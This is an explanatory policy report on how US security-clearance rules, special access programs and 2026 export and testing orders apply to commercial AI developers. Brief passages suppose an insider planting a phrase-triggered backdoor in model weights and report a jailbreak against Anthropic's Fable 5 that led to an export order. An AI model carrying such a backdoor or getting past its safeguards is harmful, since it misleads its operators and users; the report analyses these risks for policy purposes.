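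If the Japanese corporation bought a majority, it could still take part in business decisions under a special security agreement, but the company might be shut out of the most sensitive work. Under a proxy agreement, the company could do any classified work it was cleared for, but the owner would lose almost all say except over large matters such as mergers, asset sales and bankruptcy. The company would also have to be viable as a business independent of its owner, which would be hard to show for a developer that trained its models on its parent's chips.

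Loans, cloud contracts and foreign customers may matter more than voting stock for an AI developer. If the Gulf fund also financed the company's next data center, officials could require the company to change the loan, reduce its foreign income, or physically separate the unit doing classified work. Corporate Compliance Insights adds that a minority investor with a veto over board decisions may call for a stronger remedy than its share of the stock would suggest.

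In ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), an industry member complains that one question on the questionnaire, about agreements with foreign persons, is so broad that answering it takes months of work on irrelevant commercial deals. She also asked for more than the 30 days companies have to report significant changes. A developer that sells to businesses in a hundred countries and raises money every few months would rarely be finished with this work.

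### The contract, the rooms and the computers

A company with a classified contract receives a DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification. The form lists the clearance the work requires, the kinds of classified information the company will see, where it may keep that information, and which security classification guides apply. If the company hires a subcontractor for part of the classified work, it must issue a separate DD Form 254 for that part.

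A contract for an AI model would need classification guides that settle some unfamiliar questions, such as whether the log of a failed answer is classified if the question was harmless, and whether engineers who tune the model on a Secret network using unclassified data may remove the tuned version from that network. The company should get written answers before work starts, because after a mistake it may no longer be allowed to open the file in dispute.

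A company with a facility clearance still needs DCSA's separate approval to store classified information on its premises, and DCSA must authorize each computer system that will hold it. The March 2026 minutes put the average time for authorizing a system at 64 days, against a limit of 90. Industry's figure for accrediting facilities was 12 to 18 months. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some of their own storage areas under DCSA's procedures. A pilot program also lets small contractors and universities rent time on a provider's classified systems instead of building their own.

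None of the rented data centers could currently hold classified data. Location rules out the sites in Ireland and Singapore, and the Virginia site would need separate machines in an approved area. The regulation defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so a technician who could read the analysts' questions would need a clearance even if she never looked at them. If a secret document got onto the commercial machines by mistake, the agency that owned the document would decide whether the company could wipe the drives or must destroy them.

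### Inspection and reporting

In fiscal 2025 DCSA did over 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). The agency had about 470 staff for industrial security and spent over $160 million. Inspectors look at how a company protects classified information, and the program does not test whether an AI model behaves as its maker claims.

If a company doesn't meet the requirements, DCSA can suspend the effect of its clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, but it may finish existing ones with the agency's consent. If DCSA revokes the clearance, the company must return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed, which would include the weights of any model trained on secret data.

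Between inspections, the company must report lost or exposed secrets, suspicious contacts, cyber incidents on classified systems, and changes in its ownership or management. It must also report foreign travel by cleared staff and anything that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability, such as an arrest or serious debts. The government also runs automated checks on cleared people, with about 984,000 enrollments from industry. ClearanceJobs reports complaints that an unresolved alert can delay someone's move to a new contract, and that there is no deadline for resolving it.

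### What the company could wall off

The imagined company could probably do secret work without changing its main business much. It would put the work in a subsidiary with 50 cleared citizens, a separate building and computers with no outside connection. The parent would give the subsidiary a copy of the weights, and the subsidiary would send nothing secret back. The 600 non-citizens could keep improving the commercial model, which would stay unclassified in all three countries.

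The company could not isolate the model's training. Its non-citizen researchers would have helped train the weights long before anyone moved the weights into a building for classified work. If one of the 1,500 staff had hidden a behavior in the model that a particular phrase would trigger, that behavior would enter the building with the model. A facility clearance would not prevent this because it protects secrets that the government gives to the company, and the people who train the original model see none of those secrets.

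Expertise is also hard to divide. Suppose the model misreads a certain kind of radar report, and the person who best understands the fault is a French researcher. The cleared team could try to reproduce the fault with unclassified data and show her the result. If that failed, the government might grant her a limited access authorization, which is a rare exception for foreign citizens with unusual skills and never extends to Top Secret. More likely, someone less able would try to fix the fault.

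All this depends on the commercial weights staying unclassified. If a new law let the government classify them, the company could not confine secrecy to a subsidiary. Most of its 600 non-citizens would lose access to the model they built, and the company would have to remove the weights from Ireland and Singapore. It might still sell the model's answers to the public from approved American facilities, but only after rebuilding most of the company.

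### How commercial models have entered classified networks

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon Web Services provided the platform and cloud services for this under a 2024 deal. A developer that only supplies weights to a cleared host may not need a facility clearance, but it does need one if its own staff will see classified information, or if it is the prime contractor and its subcontractors will.

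In May 2025, OpenAI took its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), from the newsletter Exponential View, a company representative arrived with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. These details come from that one account, but *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, confirms that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado.

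The Defense Department's May 2026 agreements with eight companies moved from single installations toward general use. The War Department announcement covers "lawful operational use" and says the department wants several suppliers to avoid becoming tied to one. Its unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, had reached over 1.3 million users in five months, which suggests how much demand there might be on the secret networks. The announcement gives no prices, dates or conditions of use. It also calls all eight frontier AI companies, although several are better known for selling chips or cloud services.

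An Impact Level describes the computing environment, not the model. On the department's published scale, Level 2 covers information cleared for public release, Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled and more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6, the highest, covers Secret information. Level 7 appears to be an informal name for networks above Secret. The same weights could run at Level 2 and Level 6, but Level 6 requires separate hardware and cleared staff to operate it.

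### Why reading classified data differs from training on it

When a model reads a secret document, its weights do not change. German describes how this works in a system built for intelligence analysts:

- The agency puts its reports in a searchable library, and the software searches only the parts that a given analyst may see.
- When the analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model together with the question.
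- The model writes an answer from them. Many systems then delete the question and the answer when the session ends.

The library controls access before any report reaches the model. An Iraq analyst who asks about agents in China gets nothing secret, because the software has no China reports to give the model. An agency that withdraws a report can delete it from the library, and the model will no longer use it. An error in the library's permissions could still show an analyst information she should not see.

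Training changes the weights, which the model uses in every conversation, so there is no reliable way to let one analyst benefit from a report the model was trained on while keeping the report from another. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for these systems, told German that with such a model "compartmentalization goes out the window." An agency also cannot simply delete a report from the weights, and may have to retrain the model from an earlier copy.

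An agency could restore need to know by training a separate model for each group of people with the same access, but it would then have many models, each trained on less information. Training still has advantages. A library is good for finding facts, but a model trained on thousands of battlefield assessments might recognize a pattern that no single passage contains.

Before training models on classified data, the Defense Department planned to run trials on material such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. The trials are sensible, but they can only show whether training makes a model more useful, not whether someone could extract secrets from it. The department could test for that by planting invented secrets in the training data and trying to extract them.

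### Hiring, speed and separate copies

A developer usually has more trouble finding cleared engineers than finding money for secure rooms. It can hire only from the minority of AI specialists who are citizens, willing to be investigated and content to do work they can't publish. It then has to wait for their clearances, which can take longer than the gap between model releases. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. At the average speed, an engineer who applied for a first Top Secret clearance in April would have received it in December.

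Companies pay people during such waits. According to the March minutes, a pilot program in the Department of the Air Force cut the time it takes to admit contractors to compartmented intelligence by 60 to 80 percent. A defense official valued the recovered working time at about $100 million a year, which gives an idea of how much delay costs the whole industry, though the figure is the department's own.

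Each secret network also needs its own copy of the model, on hardware that the company can't use for commercial customers even when it is idle. These copies go out of date, which matters most when the developer discovers a way around the model's safeguards. It can fix the public version the same day, but an air-gapped copy stays vulnerable until someone carries in an update. The developer also can't see how people use that copy, so it can't learn from their complaints or enforce its usage rules.

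### Dependence on one customer

The Defense Department is a small customer for a large AI company. Anthropic's 2025 contract with it was worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, compare this with annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 and over $47 billion in May. Even if the department had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4 percent of revenue at the February rate and 0.4 percent at the May rate. But the department also has power over its contractors, which buy AI for their own use, and it tried to use that power in 2026.

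The dispute began over the conditions Anthropic put on its models, not over any failure to protect secrets. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special government usage policy. In September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth later threatened to use the Defense Production Act over those two.

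On February 27, 2026, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

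Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On August 27, a federal district court in California permanently blocked the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing business with the company. That law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," and the court found that it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court also found that the department had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

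On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation whatever the motive, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

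The department therefore has less power than Hegseth claimed in February but more than an ordinary customer. It can remove a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it can't currently make those contractors drop the supplier in their other business.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could fit the definition. The law requires the defense secretary to find that removal is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority treated the missing procedural steps as harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that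 Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of any developer.

The department's underlying worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a model will refuse a lawful task, and a supplier's promise to sort out refusals afterward does little to help. But the department could have met that need by letting the contract end and buying from others, as it did in May. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief by 17 former officials, who point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding and warn that the ruling will discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

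Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. In the latest known step, the government replied on November 18, urging the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The financial damage is hard to judge. Some defense contractors stopped using Claude after the February announcement, while others waited. But Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the next day. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defense contractors could not count on consumers to make up its losses.

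### Vetting staff by risk instead of nationality

The citizenship rule for clearances protects classified information, but most of what a thief would want from an AI company is unclassified. Export law protects some of this unclassified material. If a company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to China. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI companies should manage the problem as aerospace and chip companies do, with written plans that specify who may access what, and should judge each person by contacts and conduct instead of nationality.

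Under the proposal, checks would become stricter as the possible damage grew:

- Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test models for biological or cyber dangers, would also answer questions about travel to certain countries, business there and continuing contacts with those countries' officials or citizens.
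- The few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would face checks modeled on those for a clearance, including continuous monitoring.

The main argument against a citizenship rule is that American AI depends on foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That overstates how many the rule would exclude, since some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. But losing even a much smaller share would be serious, and many of those excluded could take their knowledge to a competitor. The rule also wouldn't stop an American from selling secrets for money.

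Judging people by their contacts can be similar to judging them by nationality. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents and visits them every year has continuing contact with Chinese citizens and regularly travels to China, and a strict reviewer could exclude her for that. The proposal would help her only if reviewers asked whether her ties gave someone real leverage over her and whether her job gave her access to anything worth stealing.

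It is also uncertain how many spies vetting would catch. The March minutes record that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. This may be because unsuitable people don't apply, or because the process misses them. An AI company should therefore also limit what any one employee can copy, to protect itself against people who pass the checks.

The proposal faces a legal obstacle in California, where most of the large AI companies are based. Under state law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get the person's written consent and let them request a copy of the report. Counterintelligence investigators do not want to show their findings to the person they suspect. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. The presidential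 memorandum of June 2026 on AI and national security already lists vetting help among the things agencies may offer.

Confidential recommendations to AI companies would solve the company's problem but leave its employees with less protection. When the government wants to refuse a clearance to a contractor's employee, it must give the employee a written statement of reasons, which the employee can contest. In one year, the Defense Department's hearings office reviewed 1,024 such statements and rejected 90, almost 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. Confidential recommendations might contain errors at a similar rate, and a researcher who lost her access would have no statement to challenge. Risk-based vetting is still better than excluding everyone of certain nationalities, if the government also gives those it turns down a hearing before someone who can see the evidence.

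## Special access programs

A facility clearance and an approved building would let the San Francisco developer's subsidiary hold Secret material, but they would not be enough for it to join a special access program (SAP), which limits access more tightly. Officials would probably use SAPs for the most sensitive military work with AI, and an engineer might then need separate permission even to learn a project's name.

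### The finding that creates a program

An official can create a special access program only if a statute requires it or if the official finds both that the threat to specific information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access at that classification level would not protect it. A general fear that rivals want American AI would not be enough, because it doesn't identify any specific information. The signals that a jammer uses against a certain radar might qualify.

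Under Executive Order 13526, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security, and their principal deputies may create a special access program, unless the president authorizes someone else. The director of national intelligence creates the programs that concern intelligence sources and methods. These officials must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and review each one every year. The number of people with access to a program should be reasonably small.

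Wholly new programs are supposed to be rare in the Defense Department. The department's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) describes a permanent structure of "umbrellas," which group similar secrets, with compartments and sub-compartments beneath them. An office with a new secret opens a temporary project and has 45 days to submit a plan explaining in plain language what needs protection, why ordinary security is not enough, and what would justify ending the program. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project lapses unless it has a waiver. The deputy secretary must approve a program for anything "new and novel," but the director of the department's SAP central office can place other secrets in an existing program if a working group agrees.

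Information in a SAP is classified Secret or Top Secret, and the program limits it to a short list of people and adds stricter rules for handling it. A SAP is not a classification level above Top Secret, although officials sometimes talk as if it were. In ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*, Plumb, a Pentagon official, hopes to bring space information "from a SAP level to a Top Secret level."

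Compartmented intelligence is harder to tell apart from a SAP, because it also restricts information to people on a list. AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, suggests that the control systems for compartmented intelligence may be the best-known intelligence SAPs. In everyday use, though, "SAP" usually means a program the Defense Department runs to protect its own weapons and operations. Permission to read intercepted messages doesn't entitle an analyst to see the plans of a secret aircraft, and a facility clearance doesn't give anyone access to a particular program either.

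### Kinds of program and degrees of concealment

AcqNotes lists three kinds of SAP in the Defense Department. Acquisition programs protect the development, testing and purchase of new systems. Intelligence programs protect especially sensitive intelligence and counterintelligence operations. Operations and support programs protect the planning and conduct of sensitive military activities. A secret AI-designed missile would probably start in an acquisition program, and a plan to use it in a particular war might belong to an operations and support program.

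The department's 2024 rules sort programs by how widely their contents should be shared. "Joint Force Integration" programs cover capabilities that commanders across the armed forces should be able to include in their plans, and "Strategic Enabler" programs are more restrictive. Officials can consider whether a person could help connect a program with related work when they decide on admission to a Joint Force Integration program, but not to a Strategic Enabler program.

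Programs also differ in how far the department conceals them. The table follows the Department of Defense's instruction.

| Status | What outsiders may know | Who in Congress may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The program exists, but its details are classified | Members of the defense committees and a few of their professional staff; the intelligence committees too, if the program concerns intelligence |
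| Unacknowledged | Nothing, including whether the program exists | The same people as for an acknowledged program |
| Waived (a type of unacknowledged program) | Nothing, including whether the program exists | The chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of each committee with jurisdiction |

Members' personal staff are not allowed access to any of these programs. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense can admit more people to a waived program, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the normal audience as eight senior members of the defense committees. Those eight can ask questions, but most are not engineers or cost analysts, and they can't show the papers to committee specialists who are. Even the budget justification for a waived program goes only to the committees' staff directors.

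Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* governs these arrangements. By March 1 each year, the defense secretary must report the total budget request for SAPs and give each program's description, milestones, past costs and expected costs. Another report, due by February 1, must justify each new program, estimate its total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which could help a committee notice duplicate spending across the military services. A separate law requires other departments to submit similar reports on new programs.

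The secretary may waive the requirement to include information in these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reasons for the waiver, to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee, so some members of Congress still learn about the program.

It is unclear whether the annual reports are still required. An editorial note in the U.S. Code lists both reporting duties as having ended on December 31, 2021, though Congress may have restored them since. The code's *Special access programs* still contained the March report when checked on August 12, 2026, but the code kept the old wording after the duties ended, so this doesn't show whether the report is still required.

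A more useful rule, which the note does not affect, bars the department from starting a SAP until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The committees can't veto the program, but they can object before the department has spent much, and they control its future budgets.

How well this works for AI may depend on what counts as a new program. The department's instruction mentions the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas. When officials add a secret to an existing program, they must tell the committees, but the instruction sets no waiting period. Yet it treats every compartment and sub-compartment as a SAP in its own right, and the law makes no exception for small ones. On a strict reading, officials should also wait 30 days before starting a new compartment for an AI-designed weapon. If they put the weapon in an existing compartment, which is the instruction's preferred approach, the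 committees might learn of it only after work had begun.

### How an engineer and a company get in

Suppose a special access program needs an engineer from the developer's subsidiary who already has a Top Secret clearance. She can't apply, and may not know the program exists. Someone already in it must nominate her and explain why she needs the information. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) also requires that she contribute to the program's work or its oversight, regardless of her seniority.

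Security staff then check her clearance, her latest investigation and anything that has come up since. She must accept that she could face a random polygraph test about espionage. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can make the test compulsory for everyone in a program, and a polygraph cannot be the only basis for granting her access. An official authorized to approve access makes the decision, and the department records it in a central database of everyone in its SAPs.

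People joining a special access program (SAP) sign an indoctrination and nondisclosure agreement before anyone briefs them on the program. Their access normally covers any sub-compartments below the part they have joined, but not the compartment next to it. They work in a room that the department has accredited for SAP material, on a network with its own security requirements. Documents there carry the words "SPECIAL ACCESS REQUIRED" and the program's nickname or codeword. When people leave the program, they are debriefed and acknowledge the debriefing, and they still may not discuss what they learned.

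The French researcher who best understands the model's faults would find it harder to join a special access program. Foreign citizens can join through agreements between governments, so the developer could not arrange access by itself. The secretary or deputy secretary would normally have to approve sharing the information with France, and the researcher would need a French clearance equivalent to the American one.

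The company goes through a similar process, in which its contract security form, the DD Form 254, determines which SAP information its staff may see. For an acknowledged program, the form is usually controlled unclassified information, with the SAP rules in a separate addendum that may be classified. For an unacknowledged program, the form is classified too. Some companies also have formal cover arrangements to hide their connection with the program. Such a company might need an innocent explanation for locking a floor, ordering a large number of computer chips, or moving its best engineers off other projects.

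Responsibility for inspections is also changing. DCSA still oversees some SAP contracts, but by the end of July 2029 it must hand that work to the military services and other parts of the Department of Defense that run the programs. The department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) leaves DCSA in charge of the ordinary classified work under the same contracts. A developer with one Navy program and one Air Force program could therefore have three sets of inspectors. Its own security officer must inspect each facility every year, outside inspectors can arrive unannounced, and a government security officer checks every 30 days that the company is fixing any faults.

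The inspectors will know the program well, but they will work for the same organization that wants it to succeed. This probably matters little when they check locks and passwords, but it could matter more if an inspector noticed that the company was using the program's secrecy to hide a technical failure.

### A weapon designed with a commercial model

Suppose the Air Force wants a small decoy drone that a certain foreign radar will mistake for a bomber. Intelligence officers have discovered how that radar tells large aircraft from small ones. A cleared team puts a copy of the developer's commercial model on the program's network, gives it the radar data and asks for designs. The model suggests thousands of combinations of shape and transmitted signal, a simulator tests them, and engineers build the best one. The parts of the project might divide like this:

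| Part | Inside the SAP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the radar's weakness | Yes, unless it stays in an intelligence compartment | The radar's owner could correct the weakness |
| Questions to the model and its answers | Yes | They repeat the radar data and reveal the purpose |
| The decoy's shape and signals | Yes | Radar operators could learn to ignore it |
| Simulator | Only the part that imitates this radar | A general flight simulator reveals nothing about the project |
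| A version of the model tuned on the radar data | Yes | Someone might extract the data from the weights |
| Engine, battery and airframe materials | Mostly no | Many drones use them, though a large order could attract attention |
| The base model | No | It contains none of the program's information |

Even if officials wanted to put the base model in a SAP, it could not easily meet the conditions. They would have to identify specific information in the model that faces an exceptional threat, and its general skill at engineering is not very specific. A SAP is also meant for a small group, whereas millions of people may already use the model. The weights would still have to pass the government control test.

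The case for protecting the base model would be stronger if an outsider could use it to reach the same design. The team could test this on its isolated copy by having someone who had not seen the intelligence ask for a decoy, using only public facts about the radar. If the answer was useless, the secret would be in the radar data, and protecting that data would be enough. If the answer was nearly right, other countries could soon produce the design the program was hiding, although the program could still hide the fact that the Air Force had built a decoy.

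If the developer were then asked to make its public model refuse such requests, the refusals could themselves reveal the secret, because anyone could ask the model about a hundred radars and see which one it would not discuss. A broad refusal to help design military decoys would reveal less but annoy more of the developer's legitimate customers.

The engineers' know-how is harder to divide. While working on the decoy, the subsidiary's staff might find a better way to connect a language model to a simulator, which would be just as useful for designing wind turbines. The parent company would want the method, and the program's security officers might fear it would reveal how the decoy works. The Department of Defense's manual has security directors approve technology transfers case by case. In January 2025 it also gave the SAP central office 180 days to develop standard guidance on intellectual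 property in SAPs, including software and license rights. The developer would be wise to settle who owns such methods while it can still decline the contract.

### The A-12 and the cost of a short access list

The Navy's A-12 shows how expensive problems in a restricted program can become before senior officials recognize them. The A-12 was a stealthy carrier attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing in a SAP under a 1988 fixed-price contract. In April 1990, after a departmental review, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was broadly on track. In June the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late and that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled the aircraft in January 1991, before one had flown, and complained that nobody could tell him what it would cost.

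A Navy inquiry in November 1990 found that analysts had used the companies' cost reports to forecast large overruns well before the April review, but managers had relied on more optimistic estimates. The inquiry put much of the blame on a culture that discouraged people from reporting bad news, and warned that the same thing could happen elsewhere.

The A-12 is weaker evidence against SAPs than it first appears, because some people with access knew about the problem, and unclassified weapons programs also go over budget while their managers remain optimistic. But secrecy probably made the warnings easier to ignore, since few outsiders could check the figures or repeat them to someone more senior. In an ordinary program, an analyst whose manager rejects her estimate may find support in an audit office, a committee or a newspaper, but in a SAP most of the people she might turn to have no access.

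Restricted access may also have kept useful knowledge from the engineers. The companies later argued in court that the government had failed to share what it had learned from earlier stealth aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide this claim because a trial would expose military secrets, and it left both sides roughly where they had been before the lawsuit. They settled in 2014. Nobody outside the programs can say whether the companies were right, but the same problem could easily arise with AI. If the decoy team found that the model made a subtle mistake with radar data, a missile team using the same model in another compartment might not be told and might repeat the mistake.

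Current rules address part of this. The department's cost assessment office gives the secretary independent advice on what SAP capabilities cost. A committee under the deputy secretary reviews the programs every year, and a working group is supposed to share good practices among them. But contractors may not give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the SAP central office. A contractor's analyst who thought her managers were hiding a cost overrun would need that office's permission to show the figures to a congressional committee, even if its members already had access to the program.

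### Waived programs and the fear of a first strike

The secrecy of an AI weapons program could also frighten other countries. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a rival government that expects powerful AI to give the United States an overwhelming military advantage. If it believed that America would use this to threaten its survival, it might attack first. They ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable, and note that the weapons most likely to worry a rival may be the ones inside SAPs. They suggest three changes:

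- The Defense Department could bar waived status for programs derived from AI. If the need became severe, Congress could amend section 119 to forbid waivers for certain AI-derived weapons.
- It could affirm that it would use AI-derived weapons developed in SAPs only in response to aggression.
- It could bring the under secretary of defense for policy, who oversees some SAPs, into diplomatic talks, so that rivals would hear from someone with real authority over the programs.

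Barring waivers would require the department to inform the full defense committees in Congress, rather than only a few leaders. More people could then object if a president planned to break the promise, and breaking it would do more political damage. But a rival would not see the programs, so it could not tell whether the department was following its own rule. A defense secretary could also quietly reverse a departmental policy. A law would be more convincing because Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

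Patell and Guest acknowledge that all three signals could backfire. By announcing special rules for AI-derived weapons, the United States might suggest that it expected to have some soon, which could speed up a rival's program or even provoke the attack the rules were meant to prevent. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since the announcement would be only weak evidence that the United States was close to an overwhelming advantage rather than an ordinary new weapon. They also think any one measure would probably be inadequate, so the United States would need to combine several.

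The definition of "AI-derived" could cause more trouble than the proposal accounts for. The decoy would clearly count because a model proposed its design, but a missile whose engineers used a model to write test software might not. Almost every weapon will soon have involved some AI in its development, so a broad definition would cover nearly everything. A narrow one would let officials keep programs waived by downplaying the model's role.

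If the definition will cover nearly everything, Congress could leave AI out of it and restrict waivers for all new weapons programs. That would give the committees the same access without announcing that AI weapons were being developed. The department would resist because it would lose waived status for weapons unrelated to AI, and there may be good reasons to waive some of them. As a compromise, a waiver could expire after a year or two unless the secretary justified it again to the committee leaders. The department already reviews waived status every year, but its own officials decide whether the reasons are still good enough.

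## Secret test thresholds and release controls in the United States

A special access program covers work that the government runs or pays for. In 2026 officials also gained influence over when companies could release models they had funded themselves and built for their own customers. As far as the public record shows, officials did not classify any of these models. Instead, they set up a secret test, used export law against one company and asked another to wait.

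### The benchmark and the 30-day window

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about models that help people break into computers. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design this process:

- Agencies maintain the classified benchmark and the threshold for a "covered frontier model." The wording seems to let the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decide both where the threshold lies and which models cross it.
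- A developer may ask, while a model is still in development, whether it is covered.
- If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners."
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This sequence would give defenders time to prepare. The government would see a dangerous model first, then operators of power grids, banks and hospitals would use it to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers could buy access to it. The order counts the 30-day window back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as the last 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

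Federal testing of commercial models predated the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. In May, Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* that OpenAI had given the government early access to that model. The order added a secret threshold and put an intelligence agency in charge of it.

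The order requires the government to protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of any model it receives. But its closing provisions create no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer would need a separate contract to hold an agency to those protections, or to the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers.

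Open-weight models fit this process badly, and the order has no separate rule for them. A developer could let the government and trusted partners test the weights before publishing them, but could not withdraw them afterward. Export law would not help much by then, since it generally doesn't apply to software and technology that anyone can already download. Officials therefore have to persuade the developer before publication, and a Chinese developer has little reason to listen. According to Semafor, Politico reported that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost ones. That limit would keep the work manageable, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that some open-weight models have come close to the frontier on cyber benchmarks. The review could therefore delay the best-guarded models while missing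 one that anyone can run without safeguards.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On June 5 the president issued a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how agencies buy and use AI, but some provisions bear on secrecy:

- *Securing companies.* Agencies had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. They may share threat intelligence, run joint attack exercises, help vet staff and improve the security of data centers. The memorandum specifically mentions distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.
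- *High-security computing.* Officials had 90 days to plan how national security agencies will get enough computing power. The plan should include AI computing facilities with high security requirements, and a range for testing AI.
- *Test methods.* The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, "at appropriate classification levels."
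- *A classified annex.* This was due by September 3, to address "sensitive national security issues."

Through these partnerships, a company could get technical support similar to what defense contractors receive, and it wouldn't need a facility clearance first. Its staff would still need clearances to read classified threat reports. The high-security facilities are for government work, but a contractor could also use one to train a model on secret data.

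Outsiders can't tell whether the annex covers commercial releases. The memorandum is addressed to agencies, so the annex can't by itself impose duties on a company. But it could instruct agencies on how to use powers they already have, such as export controls, and a company might then face a decision based on a policy it could not read.

### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two closely related models on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which was stronger at cybersecurity, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

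The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

The legal authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls Lutnick's letter an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular item, without publishing a general rule. Companies largely cannot challenge these decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual way to challenge an agency in court, because the 2018 law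 exempts export control decisions from that act. They could still bring a constitutional claim.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It also says that the evidence was only verbal and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't check either side's judgment.

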